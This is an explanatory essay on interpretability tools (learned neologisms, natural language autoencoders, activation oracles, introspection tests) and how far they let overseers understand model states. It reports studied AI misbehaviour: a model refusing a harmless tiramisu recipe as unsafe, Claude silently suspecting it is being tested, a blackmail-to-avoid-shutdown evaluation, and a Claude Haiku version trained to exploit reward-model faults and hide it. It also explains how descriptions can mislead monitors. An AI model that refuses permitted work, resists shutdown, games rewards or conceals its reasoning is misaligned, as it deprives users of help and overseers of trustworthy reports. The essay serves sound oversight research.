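Two other words came closer to machine concepts. One stood for answers to which Gemini, a larger Google model, would assign a higher probability than to its usual ones, a quality people have no name for. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time with this word, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead. The other word, from the position paper, stood for whatever an earlier Gemma model rated highly in its own answers. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely not"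 this word, the model refused on the grounds that the recipe might be unsafe. Its lowest-rated answers were often refusals. On average, though, it rated its "extremely" answers only modestly higher than its "extremely not" answers, at 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5.

### Asking what the word means

After this training, Gemma could often say something sensible about a new word, although it had only seen the word in requests. For example, it described the word for wrong answers as standing for incomplete or meaningless replies, "like a digital shrug". Hewitt and colleagues call a model's own description of what a new word means to it self-verbalization.

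The model could have made up such a description, so the researchers check it with plug-in evaluation: they replace the new word in the request with the description and see whether the model behaves the same way. If "Give me an unrivaled answer" makes Gemma flatter the user, as the new word does, then "unrivaled" describes at least part of the new word's effect.

The long descriptions in the table come from asking Gemma twelve questions, such as what kind of answers the word produces. The researchers wrote the opening words of each reply, Gemma completed it, and Gemini-2.5-Flash then summarised the replies as an instruction. Gemini also received Gemma's answers to the same questions without the new word.

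This makes the 83% hard to interpret, because the questions included the new word and so could also trigger the behaviour. If a model flatters its questioner throughout a questionnaire, the summariser can see the flattery in its answers, whether or not the model can describe what it is doing. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that something similar happened with the word for frequent use of "like". Gemini may have noticed how often "like" appeared in Gemma's replies without Gemma mentioning it. Demonstrating a concept can be as useful to an overseer as explaining it, but only an explanation is evidence that the model can report what the word means.

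Some of Gemma's synonyms have a different problem, because they seem to describe the embedding a new word started from and not what the word learned in training. The word for frequent use of "like" started from the embedding of "single", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "solitary", "lone", "isolated", "single" and "alone". The word for short answers started from "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact", "precise" and "accurate". In both cases, training changed the word's effect much more than it changed Gemma's description of the word.

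Plug-in evaluation caught this for "like", where the synonyms closed at most 5% of the gap. But a synonym can pass the test without matching the word's meaning. Asking for a "precise" answer closed 48% of the gap for short answers, probably because precise answers tend to be short.

Matching averages can hide differences between individual cases. Sastre and Rosá (2026), in *Concept Tokens*, trained a new word on 20 paragraphs defining hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up, rather than on example answers. They then instructed Llama 3.1 8B not to produce what the word stood for and asked it 1,000 factual questions. It made up 21.9% of its answers, compared with 28.7% without the instruction. When the prompt contained the full definitions instead of the new word, the figure was 21.6%, and the proportions of correct answers and refusals were also nearly identical. Yet the two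 prompts often led to different results on the same question. Their agreement was 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An overseer who compared only the totals would have concluded that the word and its definition were equivalent for the model. The plain English word "hallucinations" did slightly better than either, at 19.1%, mostly because the model declined to answer more often.

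### A "lack" answer

Hewitt and colleagues got the idea for plug-in evaluation from an odd result. They had trained a word on single-sentence answers and asked Gemma for ten synonyms. Gemma produced words such as "absence", "void" and "lack", along with a nonsensical claim that the word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without".

The researchers nearly counted this as a failure but tried "lack" anyway. When they added "Give me a lack answer" to their questions, Gemma's answers shrank from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Its tiramisu recipe was little more than the words "mascarpone", "coffee" and "ladyfingers", and an instruction to repeat. Gemini-2.5-Flash had never been given the new word, but the same request cut its median answer from 37 sentences to 4.

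The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym for the new word, because the two seem unrelated to people but affect models similarly. In some ways, "lack" describes the new word better than "single-sentence" does. According to *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a blog post about the project, Gemma isn't nearly as terse when asked for a single-sentence answer. The researchers chose the training answers for their length, but the new word also came to stand for their clipped tone.

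Gemma also suggested "record" as a synonym for the word, but it had no effect, so not just any strange request shortens the answers. It is less clear that "lack" is a "machine-only" synonym, because a person asked for a "lack answer" might also guess that something short was wanted, and the researchers relied on their own sense of English. Gemma and Gemini also come from the same company, so the transfer between them is weak evidence about other models. With Mistral, Park and colleagues got more ordinary synonyms, such as "brief", "fleeting" and "succinct" for the short-answer word.

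The false story about Greek also matters for overseers, because a model can say something useful about a word while giving a made-up reason for it. Passing a plug-in evaluation therefore doesn't show that the rest of the explanation is true.

### Evil or dread?

Most of these words stood for kinds of answers. An overseer also wants words for patterns inside the model, and in 2026 researchers used neologism learning to investigate one such pattern. They added a steering vector to a model's activations, collected what the model wrote, and trained a new word on those answers. They could then ask the model what the vector meant to it by asking about the word.

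The experiment used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a vector for "evil", which is the difference between the model's average activations for evil and normal answers. With the vector added, the model's answers scored an average of 92.89 out of 100 for evil, as rated by another model, so by that measure the label "evil" fitted the vector.

The researchers trained one word on answers that Qwen had written when told to be evil, and another on answers it had written while steered with the vector. Qwen described the first word as evil and the second mainly as existential dread, with only a hint of evil. Yet answers written with the second word lay even further along the evil direction than the steered answers used to train it.

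To test this, they told the unmodified model to be dreadful but not evil. Asked how to become powerful, it wrote gloomily that power is a mirage in an uncaring universe. These answers scored only 18.71 for evil, but lay about as far along the evil direction as the steered answers. An overseer who used this direction to detect evil would therefore flag answers that were gloomy but harmless.

Two other vectors showed related problems. Qwen described the word for sycophancy mostly as warmth, and answers that were "warm but not sycophantic" scored 55.37 for sycophancy, compared with 89.13 for steered answers. It described the word for hallucination as mysticism. The "off-target" answers for that word still scored high for hallucination, perhaps because the rater objected when the model corrected a user's false claim and then played along with it.

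The researchers conclude that their "evil" vector is better understood as a dread vector that leads to evil when the model expresses it freely. That may go too far, because when they told the model to be evil but not dreadful, its answers lay almost as far along the direction as the dreadful ones. The direction seems to cover both evil and dread, so an overseer who renamed it "dread" would still have a label that fits badly.

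One reader suggested that the examples were at fault, because real villains mostly talk like everyone else, perhaps with more self-righteousness, while the "evil" answers sounded like a teenager being dramatic. If so, the vector captured its examples well, but people had mislabeled them. Another reader was impressed mainly by how much unintended meaning steering vectors carry and how hard it is to train a new word that a model will describe faithfully. This reader also asked what the results would look like in the full space of activations, since the graphs reduced each answer to a single number.

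The result held across several random starts and steering strengths, but for only one small model. The researchers also had to write the start of Qwen's replies, because otherwise it often treated the new word as a typo. They don't know why only the word trained on steered answers produced the dread. Still, the description led them to a prediction they could test without the new word, and the prediction was right. Using a self-verbalization to make testable predictions is better than accepting it as a report.

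### Can the model use the word itself?

In the original method, a model can read the new word but not write it. A model uses one list of numbers, the embedding, to read a token and a second list to score it as a possible next token. Hewitt and colleagues train only the embedding and don't allow the model to produce the word.

Park and colleagues did allow it, but they didn't train the model to do so. When they asked Mistral about the new word for child-friendly answers, it sometimes made up other words, such as "poornessily", which it explained as making things simple for everyone. Park and colleagues interpret this as a failed attempt to produce the new word, which the model had never seen in an answer, rather than as a proposal for a better name.

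Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, trained both lists of numbers so that the model could write the word. They wanted a word that would keep harmful habits separate from the rest of a model's behaviour, but their training also taught the model to talk about the concept. The model had to give answers on request, name the behaviour in a text, say whether a text contained it, pick which of two texts contained more of it, and choose a change that would remove it.

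These extra questions were necessary. In early tests on two small Qwen models, Africa and Holmes asked whether the model could recognise the concept in new texts, and whether its verdict on a pair of texts stayed the same when the texts appeared in the opposite order. Words trained only with "Give me a ___ answer" failed in 11 of 12 cases. Words trained with the questions passed in 17 of 18 runs, though they had an advantage because the tests resembled their training. The failures show that a model can follow a word as an instruction without being able to use it as a name. An overseer who has taught a model to give "velvety" answers can't assume that it will recognise velvety answers written by someone else.

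In three larger models, each with about 30 billion parameters, the new words worked much better as names. For nearly all the words, the models recognised the concept and compared texts with 93% to 100% accuracy. Producing the word was harder. On the words for reckless sports and financial advice, Gemma-4-31B named the behaviour correctly in only 44% to 65% of tests, although Qwen and OLMo did better.

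Their descriptions were worse still. Africa and Holmes asked each model 90 times for a one-word meaning or synonym of the word for reckless sports advice. Qwen's most common answer was "imbalance", but it also gave "risky", "careless" and "negligence" a few times. Gemma mostly said "understand" and "lied". The new word had started as a copy of "thing", and OLMo answered "entity" and "object", much as it did for an untrained copy. Gemma-3's synonyms showed the same pattern, which recurs here in a newer and larger model. One-word answers leave little room for explanation, and these models might do better with a questionnaire. But they could apply the word almost perfectly while saying little that was useful about it, so an overseer should test how a model uses a word separately from how it defines it.

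Training the whole model is another way to give a word meaning. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model on about 300 million tokens of documents describing a new word as the marker of a quarantine mode, in which AI systems could misbehave for research purposes. After further training on bad advice in this mode, the model misbehaved less outside it than a model that had not been trained on the documents. But prompts that merely resembled the quarantine instructions also brought back some of the misbehaviour, so the effect was not tied to the word alone.

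O'Brien and colleagues also point out that developers can block the model from writing the word, which stops it from putting itself into quarantine mode. Words that name dangerous behaviour call for caution, because a model that can write such a word can also give itself the instruction it stands for.

### How far is this a dialogue?

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability (2025)* describes what a real conversation about a model's workings would involve. Over many turns, the model would build up a picture of what its user knows and use this to help the user understand the model better.

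Neologism learning includes only a small part of this back-and-forth. The researcher picks the concept, collects the examples and trains the word. The model then answers questions about the word, but its answers don't change the word's meaning. In the tangram game, a matcher who found "the rabbit" unclear could ask for more detail or offer another name. A model that has learned a new word can't reject it for covering two different things or suggest a different boundary.

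An overseer could carry out some of this negotiation for the model. If the model described the word for flattery as "warmth", she could write answers that are warm but not flattering and see whether it applied the word to them. If it did, she could add them to the rejected answers and train the word again. Each round would be another test of the word, as each new trial was in the tangram game. The researchers in these studies trained and tested their words but didn't correct them this way.

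With stronger models, she may not need to train the word in until she and the model have settled on its meaning. Hewitt and colleagues also put ten examples of a concept in the prompt, along with an invented name for it. Gemma-3-4B closed only 46% of the gap this way, but Gemini-2.5-Flash closed 96% and Gemini-2.5-Pro 86%. Because the word is ordinary text, the model can write it, ask about it and propose a different one. Hewitt and colleagues measured only whether the model's answers fitted the examples, so we don't know how well such a discussion would go. The word would also disappear with the conversation, so to keep it she could then train it into the model from the cases they had agreed on.

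## Can a model's internal states be put into ordinary words?

Neologism learning starts from a concept that someone has already chosen. An overseer who doesn't know what she is looking for would rather read a description of the model's state in plain English. Researchers now have several tools that write such descriptions, and some researchers simply ask the model. The descriptions use existing words, but the overseer still has to find out whether a word like "deception" or "test" means the same thing in a description as it does to her.

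### Labels for features

Sparse autoencoders learn their features only by reconstructing activations. As Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, nothing in this training requires the features to make sense to people. Afterwards, a person or a language model reads the passages on which a feature is most active, looks for what they have in common and writes a short label. OpenAI researchers automated this labeling in 2023 for single neurons in GPT-2, an older model, and others then applied the method to sparse autoencoders. Researchers score a label by testing how well it predicts where the feature will be active in other text.

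A label can be too narrow if it is based only on the passages that activate a feature most strongly. If a feature responds most to wedding speeches and less to other kinds of praise, the labeller may write "wedding speeches" and miss the other kinds.

A label that is too broad can be harder to catch. Suppose a feature is active on one text in 1,000, always a clause about ending a lease, and its label is "legal text", which fits 20 texts in 1,000. If a researcher tests the label on ten texts where the feature is active and ten random ones where it isn't, the label will be wrong on 0.2 of them on average, so it will look 99% accurate. But the feature is active on only 5% of the texts that the label fits.

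A label with a high score may still name something that only accompanies what the feature responds to, as "glow" named the chirpy tone that came with flattery. The OpenAI researchers warned that their score doesn't distinguish the two, and that such a label may fail on different texts.

### Rebuilding an activation from its description

Anthropic's natural language autoencoder, published in May 2026, uses English in place of the dictionary. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make two modified copies of the model they want to study. One is a verbalizer, which turns an activation into a description. The other is a reconstructor, which tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training repeats the following steps:

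1. Run ordinary text through the original model and record an activation, usually about two-thirds of the way through the layers.
2. Insert this activation into the verbalizer's input, where the embedding of a word would normally go, along with a fixed instruction to describe it. The verbalizer writes four or five short snippets.
3. Give the snippets to the reconstructor, which produces a list of numbers.
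4. Measure how far this list is from the original activation.
5. Adjust the reconstructor to reduce the distance, and reward the verbalizer for descriptions that led to a small one.

The quantity that both modules work to reduce is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2\big], \qquad z \sim V(h)$$

Here $h$ is the activation, scaled to length 1, $z$ is the description that the verbalizer $V$ writes for it, and $R(z)$ is the reconstructor's version of the activation. $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over many activations and descriptions. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

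$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2\big]}$$

Always guessing the average activation $\bar h$ gives a score of 0, and a perfect copy gives 1. For three Claude models, the pairs reached scores between 0.6 and 0.8.

Without initial training, the verbalizer writes nonsense, because a language model has never been given one of its own later activations in place of a word. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and write down what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They first trained both modules on these summaries, which gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4 before the main training began. During the main training, a penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to this starting style, so its vocabulary begins with one Claude model's guesses about what a language model attends to.

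*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a pair trained for one model also works on lightly retrained versions of it, where it explains nearly as much of the variance. So an overseer may not need to train a new pair after every small update.

### The overseer as a bystander

The verbalizer and the reconstructor are playing a reference game. The verbalizer is the director, the reconstructor is the matcher, and the activation takes the place of the tangram, except that the reconstructor has to produce the activation instead of picking it out from several. Both improve through feedback, as the students did. The overseer is a bystander, and bystanders are poorly placed to understand even a conversation between people. She reads the messages but never takes a turn, and the score doesn't depend on whether she understands them.

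In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) proves that the reconstruction score can't show whether a reader will understand the descriptions. Suppose the verbalizer swapped the words "test" and "holiday" wherever they occurred, and the reconstructor swapped them back before reading. For any such rewriting $\sigma$ that can be undone,

$$R\big(\sigma^{-1}(\sigma(V(h)))\big) = R(V(h))$$

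Every rebuilt activation and the score stay the same, but an overseer would now read that Claude is thinking about a holiday when it is thinking about a test.

The proof shows what the score allows, but training may produce something else. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues skipped the first stage of training on summaries, some early runs slid into garbled text while their scores rose. With that stage included, the finished descriptions seem to work mostly through their ordinary meaning, since the score fell only slightly when the researchers paraphrased them, shuffled their points or translated them into French.

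Readable English can still be implausible. Denamganaï cites an experiment in which Zhang and Turner started a pair off with unlikely descriptions. That pair scored 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a standard pair, but judges found only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the standard pair.

Denamganaï therefore tested what a reader can learn from a verbalizer's descriptions, using Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. For each of more than 90 conversations, a language model wrote short true accounts of aspects of it, such as its topic, then made false versions by changing one or two claims, for example by replacing "trademark" with "copyright". Another language model, standing in for the overseer, read the verbalizer's description of one activation from the end of the conversation and had to pick out the true account from among up to eight false versions.

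Some rivals look false even to a reader with no evidence. To allow for this, Denamganaï also ran the test with descriptions from the wrong conversation and calculated

$$\text{gain} = \frac{A - A_0}{1 - A_0}$$

$A$ is the average share of rivals that the true account beat, with ties counting as half, and $A_0$ is the same share with the wrong description. For Qwen, $A$ was 0.615 and $A_0$ was 0.563, a gain of 12%. For Gemma, the gain was about 25%. When the same reader had the transcript, the gain was 92% to 100%.

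When the alternatives were true accounts of other conversations, readers of Qwen's activations and descriptions gained 58% to 74%. A description therefore helps a good deal in identifying which conversation it came from, but little in telling which of two similar claims is true. Denamganaï argues that this is to be expected, because the verbalizer is never trained to rule out claims that are close but false.

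Some of this failure may be due to missing information, since one activation may not contain every detail of a conversation. But missing information doesn't explain the results of another of Denamganaï's experiments, in which the models answered multiple-choice questions after a hint. A probe could detect from the activation whether the hint had changed the answer, yet the descriptions never mentioned the hint. Readers gained at most 8% from the descriptions once Denamganaï had removed a shortcut that relied on knowing the right answers.

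### What Claude did not say

The best-known use of these descriptions is to check whether a model believes it is being tested when it doesn't say so. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the work, gives figures for Claude Opus 4.6. In a test of whether Claude does damage while writing code, for example by deleting important files, the descriptions showed signs of this belief 16% of the time, although Claude never mentioned it. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and under 1% in ordinary use by people who had agreed to share their data.

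The researchers took descriptions at 50 random points in each transcript and counted the transcript if any of them mentioned a test. If one description in 1,000 mentioned a test for no good reason, this rule would count about 5% of transcripts. In a comparison set of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's own programmers, they counted two, and both were conversations about designing tests. They counted more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten Claude never voiced any suspicion.

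The method also misses cases. In a test where Claude could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer, the descriptions mentioned a test less often than Claude wrote that it suspected one. The descriptions covered only fifty points in a response of several thousand tokens, which may explain some of the misses, but even those taken right next to Claude's written suspicions often showed no sign of them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the figures only to compare situations.

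Two predictions had already come true, about real use and about more realistic tests. The researchers also tried a steering vector, made from the difference between the model's activations on a prompt saying it was being tested and on a similar prompt without that statement. Adding the vector made the model mention testing more often in all six evaluations, and subtracting it reduced these mentions.

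Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use, but they doubt that anyone has shown it to be a belief. A state that represented artificial-sounding prompts or a benchmark's format would respond to the same changes in the same way. Steering partly addresses this objection, since the vector came from an explicit statement about testing. But it shows only that the verbalizer can describe that pattern when researchers insert it, and the state that arises without steering may be different.

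Descriptions of a model's internal states can be useful even when their exact meaning is in doubt. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. Long before one such answer began, the descriptions kept mentioning Russian, as if the model had decided that the user's first language was "really" Russian. This led the researchers to look for and find training examples with translated questions and untranslated answers. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical in *Would this change your answer?*, because they found that Claude could guess this cause, and those of the original study's other published cases, from an account of the behaviour alone.

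An audit is a stronger test because the researchers know the answer. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit known faults in reward models, the programs that score answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. For instance, it put chocolate in recipes because it had learned that reward models give chocolate higher scores. An AI agent had to find the common cause of this and dozens of other odd habits. Without access to the training data, it succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts when it could use the descriptions, and in under 3% with other tools. A sparse autoencoder offered a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for faults in reward models.

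The verbalizer in this audit started as a copy of the deceptive model, so it had learned about the same faults. Its descriptions may have drawn on its own memory as well as on the activation. This matters little if the overseer wants to expose a secret, but it does matter if they want to know what the model was thinking at a particular moment.

### Right theme, wrong details

The descriptions often contain false claims about the text the model has just read. For example, after the model read a passage on Korean historical records, one description said that the text mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a particular set of royal records. The passage was about such records but never named that set.

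Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked many claims from the descriptions against the original text. Claims about a general theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations, and most false claims were at least partly related to the text. Claims that also appeared in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. On average, removing a true claim from a description harmed the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too inconsistent to show whether a particular claim was true. The researchers look for repeated themes and confirm important findings by other methods.

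These checks work because anyone can reread the text. The claims that matter most to an overseer are about the model's beliefs or plans, and she has no text to check those against.

More training didn't reduce the rate of false claims. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) therefore added a judge that rewarded the verbalizer for true claims about the text and penalised false ones. This made the claims considerably more accurate. But when they used the judge throughout training, the descriptions became vague and heavily hedged, so they used it only for the last 50 rounds.

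Bazzani and Mossing also found that descriptions can become less useful even as the reconstruction score improves. Scores on all their tests improved over the first 100 rounds of training. Over the next 400, the descriptions became worse at revealing how Qwen3-8B had solved a maths problem and when a book's author had lived, while the reconstruction kept improving. They suspect that such information contributes little to the reconstruction, so details that contribute more replace it. An activation could be reconstructed well from a description that repeated the text word for word, but an overseer would learn nothing from it.

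Descriptions of Qwen3-8B's activations revealed information that the model couldn't easily report. Bazzani and Mossing asked it to judge the age of a blogger, the period of a book, or the native language of someone writing in English, wording each question 32 ways. For almost every wording, Qwen did better when it read descriptions of a few of its own activations than when it read the text itself. Ordinary training may not have taught Qwen to use this information in its answers. The verbalizer, itself a retrained copy of Qwen, may instead have worked some of it out from clues in the activation. A much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, did far better from the text alone, so an overseer would learn less about a model of that kind from these descriptions.

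### Asking questions about an activation

A natural language autoencoder describes whatever helps to rebuild the activation, but an overseer may want to know something else. In 2024, Alexander Pan and colleagues proposed LatentQA, in which a verbalizer answers questions about activations. Training questions with known answers are hard to find, so researchers put something known into the model, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains. For example, a researcher instructs the model to talk like a pirate and records its activations. Another model writes a question about the assistant's manner, along with the correct answer, and the verbalizer learns to give that answer from the activations.

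Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained verbalizers on a wider range of tasks in *Activation Oracles*. To the questions about instructions they added yes-or-no questions, such as whether a film review is positive, and a task in which the oracle predicts the words just before or after the activations. This last task needs no human answers, so any text can supply examples. The oracle's input contains one placeholder for each activation, followed by a question in plain English. At each placeholder, the researchers change the oracle's own activation $h$ to

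$$h' = h + \lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

where $v$ is the activation under study. Dividing $v$ by its length and multiplying by the length of $h$ makes the two equally strong, whichever layer $v$ comes from.

The oracles were tested on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. Twenty of these models gave hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. The oracles named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internal states. On models that followed a hidden instruction, the oracles were right 59% of the time, compared with 52%.

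The secret words matter because of an objection that Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) raise in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* If a text mentions an athlete and a verbalizer names the athlete's sport, the verbalizer may have recovered only the name from the activation and supplied the sport from its own knowledge. Li and colleagues compared a LatentQA verbalizer for Llama 3.1 8B with the same model reading only the text. On six types of question like the athlete example, both averaged 64%. With Ministral 8B, the model reading only the text averaged 68% and the verbalizer 61%. In other experiments, when the verbalizer had information that the model under study lacked, it often attributed that information to the model.

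A secret word that appears nowhere in the text is better evidence, because rebuilding the text wouldn't reveal it. But Karvonen, Ong and colleagues note that secrets from such narrow training are unusually easy to find. Looking for a concept that is active at the start of the model's answer but absent from the conversation works well, whereas most causes of ordinary behaviour are already in the conversation.

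The main advantage of an oracle is that the overseer can ask follow-up questions. If it says that the model is hiding something, she can ask what, and then from whom. But each question also suggests an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues retrained some of their verbalizers to answer questions, and found that simply rewording the questions moved scores by up to ten points in either direction. One oracle, asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, confidently gave an unrelated explanation of why a certain name was easy to remember.

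In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) trace some of the guessing to the training questions. Many LatentQA questions are about details that the activations probably don't contain, so an oracle learns to invent something or stay vague. They split a model's written reasoning in two and asked about the second part using activations from the first, choosing questions that would be hard to answer from the words of the first part alone. With this and other changes, the score on their tests rose from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance, but the oracles still often made things up.

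Bauer and colleagues also recommend asking the same question several times. An oracle's answers about the secret words were right 46.6% of the time. When they took ten answers and kept only cases where at least eight agreed, 94.3% were right, but only 19.4% of cases remained. This is a good way to spot a wild guess, but it wouldn't expose a mistake that the oracle makes every time.

An overseer who reads only an oracle's answers can also miss information in the probabilities behind them. On a question about sycophancy, an older oracle for Qwen nearly always answered "no" and was right half the time, no better than chance. But it gave "yes" a higher probability for a sycophantic case than for an ordinary one 83% of the time.

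### Asking the model itself

With all these tools, another model describes the activation. An overseer could instead ask the model itself what state it is in, but she would need to know the right answer to judge the reply. Lindsey's experiments solve this by injecting a known concept into the model's activations. To get the pattern for a word, Lindsey recorded Claude's activations as it read a request to talk about that word, and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey told Claude that a researcher could inject "thoughts" and would do so on half the trials, then asked whether it noticed one and, if so, what it was about.

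The best models missed most of the injected thoughts, but they almost never reported one when there was none. To check whether the patterns just made Claude more likely to say "yes", Lindsey also injected them while asking questions whose answer was plainly "no". Claude didn't agree more often. In successful trials, Claude reported noticing something before it had written the word, so it can't have inferred the injection from its own answer. By contrast, the version of Claude with a strengthened Golden Gate Bridge pattern could discover its obsession by reading what it had written.

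In another experiment, Lindsey placed an unrelated word in Claude's answer and asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude usually called it a mistake. When Lindsey also injected the word's pattern into the activations from before the answer, Claude more often said it had meant the word and made up a reason for it. Claude's judgement therefore seems to have depended on an internal state, but an overseer can't easily separate that judgement from the made-up reason when both come in one sentence.

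A correct report is some evidence that a model can detect an internal state, though success in Zou and colleagues' trials depended heavily on how they labelled the possible answers. A model's failure to mention a state is very weak evidence that the state is absent, because the models in Ferrara's work acted on an injected pain pattern without mentioning it.

Researchers can also run this test on an outside tool. Bazzani and Mossing injected 58 concepts, adapted from Lindsey's, into Qwen3-8B and checked whether a verbalizer's description of the activations revealed them. The verbalizer was trained on activations from layer 24, but it revealed concepts injected at layer 12 more reliably when it read layer 12 or 18 than when it read layer 24. A version that read many layers at once did better. An overseer could run the same trials on the model and a verbalizer to find which states the model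 leaves out of its reports.

Another problem is that a model asked about a state nobody injected may answer as an outsider would. If an overseer asks Claude whether it thought a conversation was a test, Claude can reread the conversation and conclude that it was, even if it hadn't noticed at the time. It might also have a reason to lie. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer a verbalizer for both reasons. It sees only a single activation, so it has less to reason from, and its training rewards a full description regardless of what the original model would report.

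Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tested whether models have information about themselves that another model couldn't learn. They trained Qwen3-8B to predict how changes to a prompt would alter its own behaviour, and trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same data about Qwen. They then swapped the two models' roles. In both cases the other model predicted the behaviour as well as the model itself did. Training made the models much better at describing their own behaviour, but apparently by teaching them facts about it, and there was no sign that they had special access to their own states. The experiment tested small models on the causes of their behaviour, so it doesn't contradict Lindsey's finding that larger models sometimes detect an injected word.

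### Testing the words

An unusual advantage of the natural language autoencoder is that an overseer can edit a description and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match, because the reconstructor turns text into activations. When Claude was about to complete a rhyme for "grab it", the description at the end of the line mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "carrots" to "cheese" and "habit" to "house", rebuilt activations from the original and edited descriptions, and used the difference as a steering vector. Claude then stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and about half the time it wrote a new rhyme to match the edit.

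The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the vector may just have made that word more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, while the user asked for an odd one, and Claude usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered with the difference, Claude gave odd numbers much more often. Šekrst and Geld reply that this shows the vector caused the change, but not what kind of cause it is. The vector may work like an extra line in the prompt saying that even numbers now lose points, rather than by altering a belief Claude already had.

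Karvonen, Ong and colleagues ran the same test on labelled features, natural language autoencoders and activation oracles. They began with odd behaviour from real conversations. For example, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a short program in which the call "randomNum(10, 2)" returns a number from 2 to 11, and it gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 answers. The program's two inputs had the familiar names "max" and "min", which misled the model. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30 answers.

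Claude Opus 4.8 then had to predict whether a given change to a prompt would alter the behaviour. It always had the transcript, and in some trials it could also use one of the tools. None of the three tools improved its predictions or those of GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour but hardly ever connected them. For changes that did alter behaviour, the autoencoder's descriptions stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases. An overseer can learn from a description what the model was representing, but still has to experiment to find out what caused the behaviour.

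The methods differ in how much say the overseer has over the words and in what she can do when a description puzzles her:

| Method | Who chooses the words | Can the overseer ask again? | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature labels | A person or model reading the most active passages | She can collect more passages, but the feature can't answer | Predict where the feature is active, or change it and watch the output |
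| Natural language autoencoder | The verbalizer, starting from Claude's style of summary | Only by sampling again or reading another token | Compare claims with the text, or edit the description and steer |
| Activation oracle | The overseer in her question, then the oracle | Yes | Ask about states with known answers |
| The model's own report | The overseer in her question, then the model | Yes | Inject a known state and look for false alarms |

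Follow-up questions matter because even simple words in a description can be unclear. To count signs that Claude suspected a test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had to decide which descriptions qualified. They counted one that mentioned the style of MMLU, a set of exam questions used to test AI models, but not one that mentioned a Nigerian exam answer. Two of the researchers judged 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with their automatic grader on 97%, so the rule was clear enough to apply. But the verbalizer had no part in making the rule, and nobody could ask it whether "exam" meant an exam for students or a test of Claude. An overseer could ask an activation oracle, but the question would supply both answers.

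## Can people learn concepts that a machine has and they lack?

A verbalizer describes activations in words that people already have. If a machine concept has no human counterpart, an overseer has to learn the concept before a word for it can help her.

Evidence from the board game Go suggests that people can learn from machines. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts how human players improved after AlphaGo's matches by breaking with traditional strategies. But a player can copy a program's moves without sharing the concept behind them. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) isolated single concepts inside a chess program and tested whether four of the world's best players could learn them.

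### Starting from the program's choices

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games to learn from. It combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search that follows promising lines of play several moves ahead. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* had already found that the network still contained many human chess concepts. Schut and colleagues wanted to find concepts that people lack, so they couldn't start from a list of human labels and started from the moves AlphaZero chose.

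For any position, the search produces a line of play that AlphaZero prefers and other lines that it rates lower. Schut and colleagues assume that some concept explains the preference, and that it corresponds to a direction $v$ along which the preferred line scores higher:

$$\min_v \lVert v\rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v\cdot z_t^{+} \ge v\cdot z_t^{-} \ \text{ for every } t$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ is the network's activation after $t$ moves of the preferred line, and $z_t^{-}$ is the same for a worse line. The term $\lVert v\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in $v$. Keeping this sum small pushes most of the numbers to zero, which helps keep irrelevant information out of the concept. Taken literally, the condition allows $v$ to be all zeros, so the preferred line has to score higher by some margin. If AlphaZero prefers a line because it avoids something, such as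 losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

Many directions will separate one good line of play from one bad one, so the researchers added worse lines that branched off one move later, two moves later and so on. Each comparison ruled out more directions. The researchers also chose positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 rating points apart, so the stronger one would score about 61% against the weaker. The difference between them was probably something AlphaZero had learned late in training.

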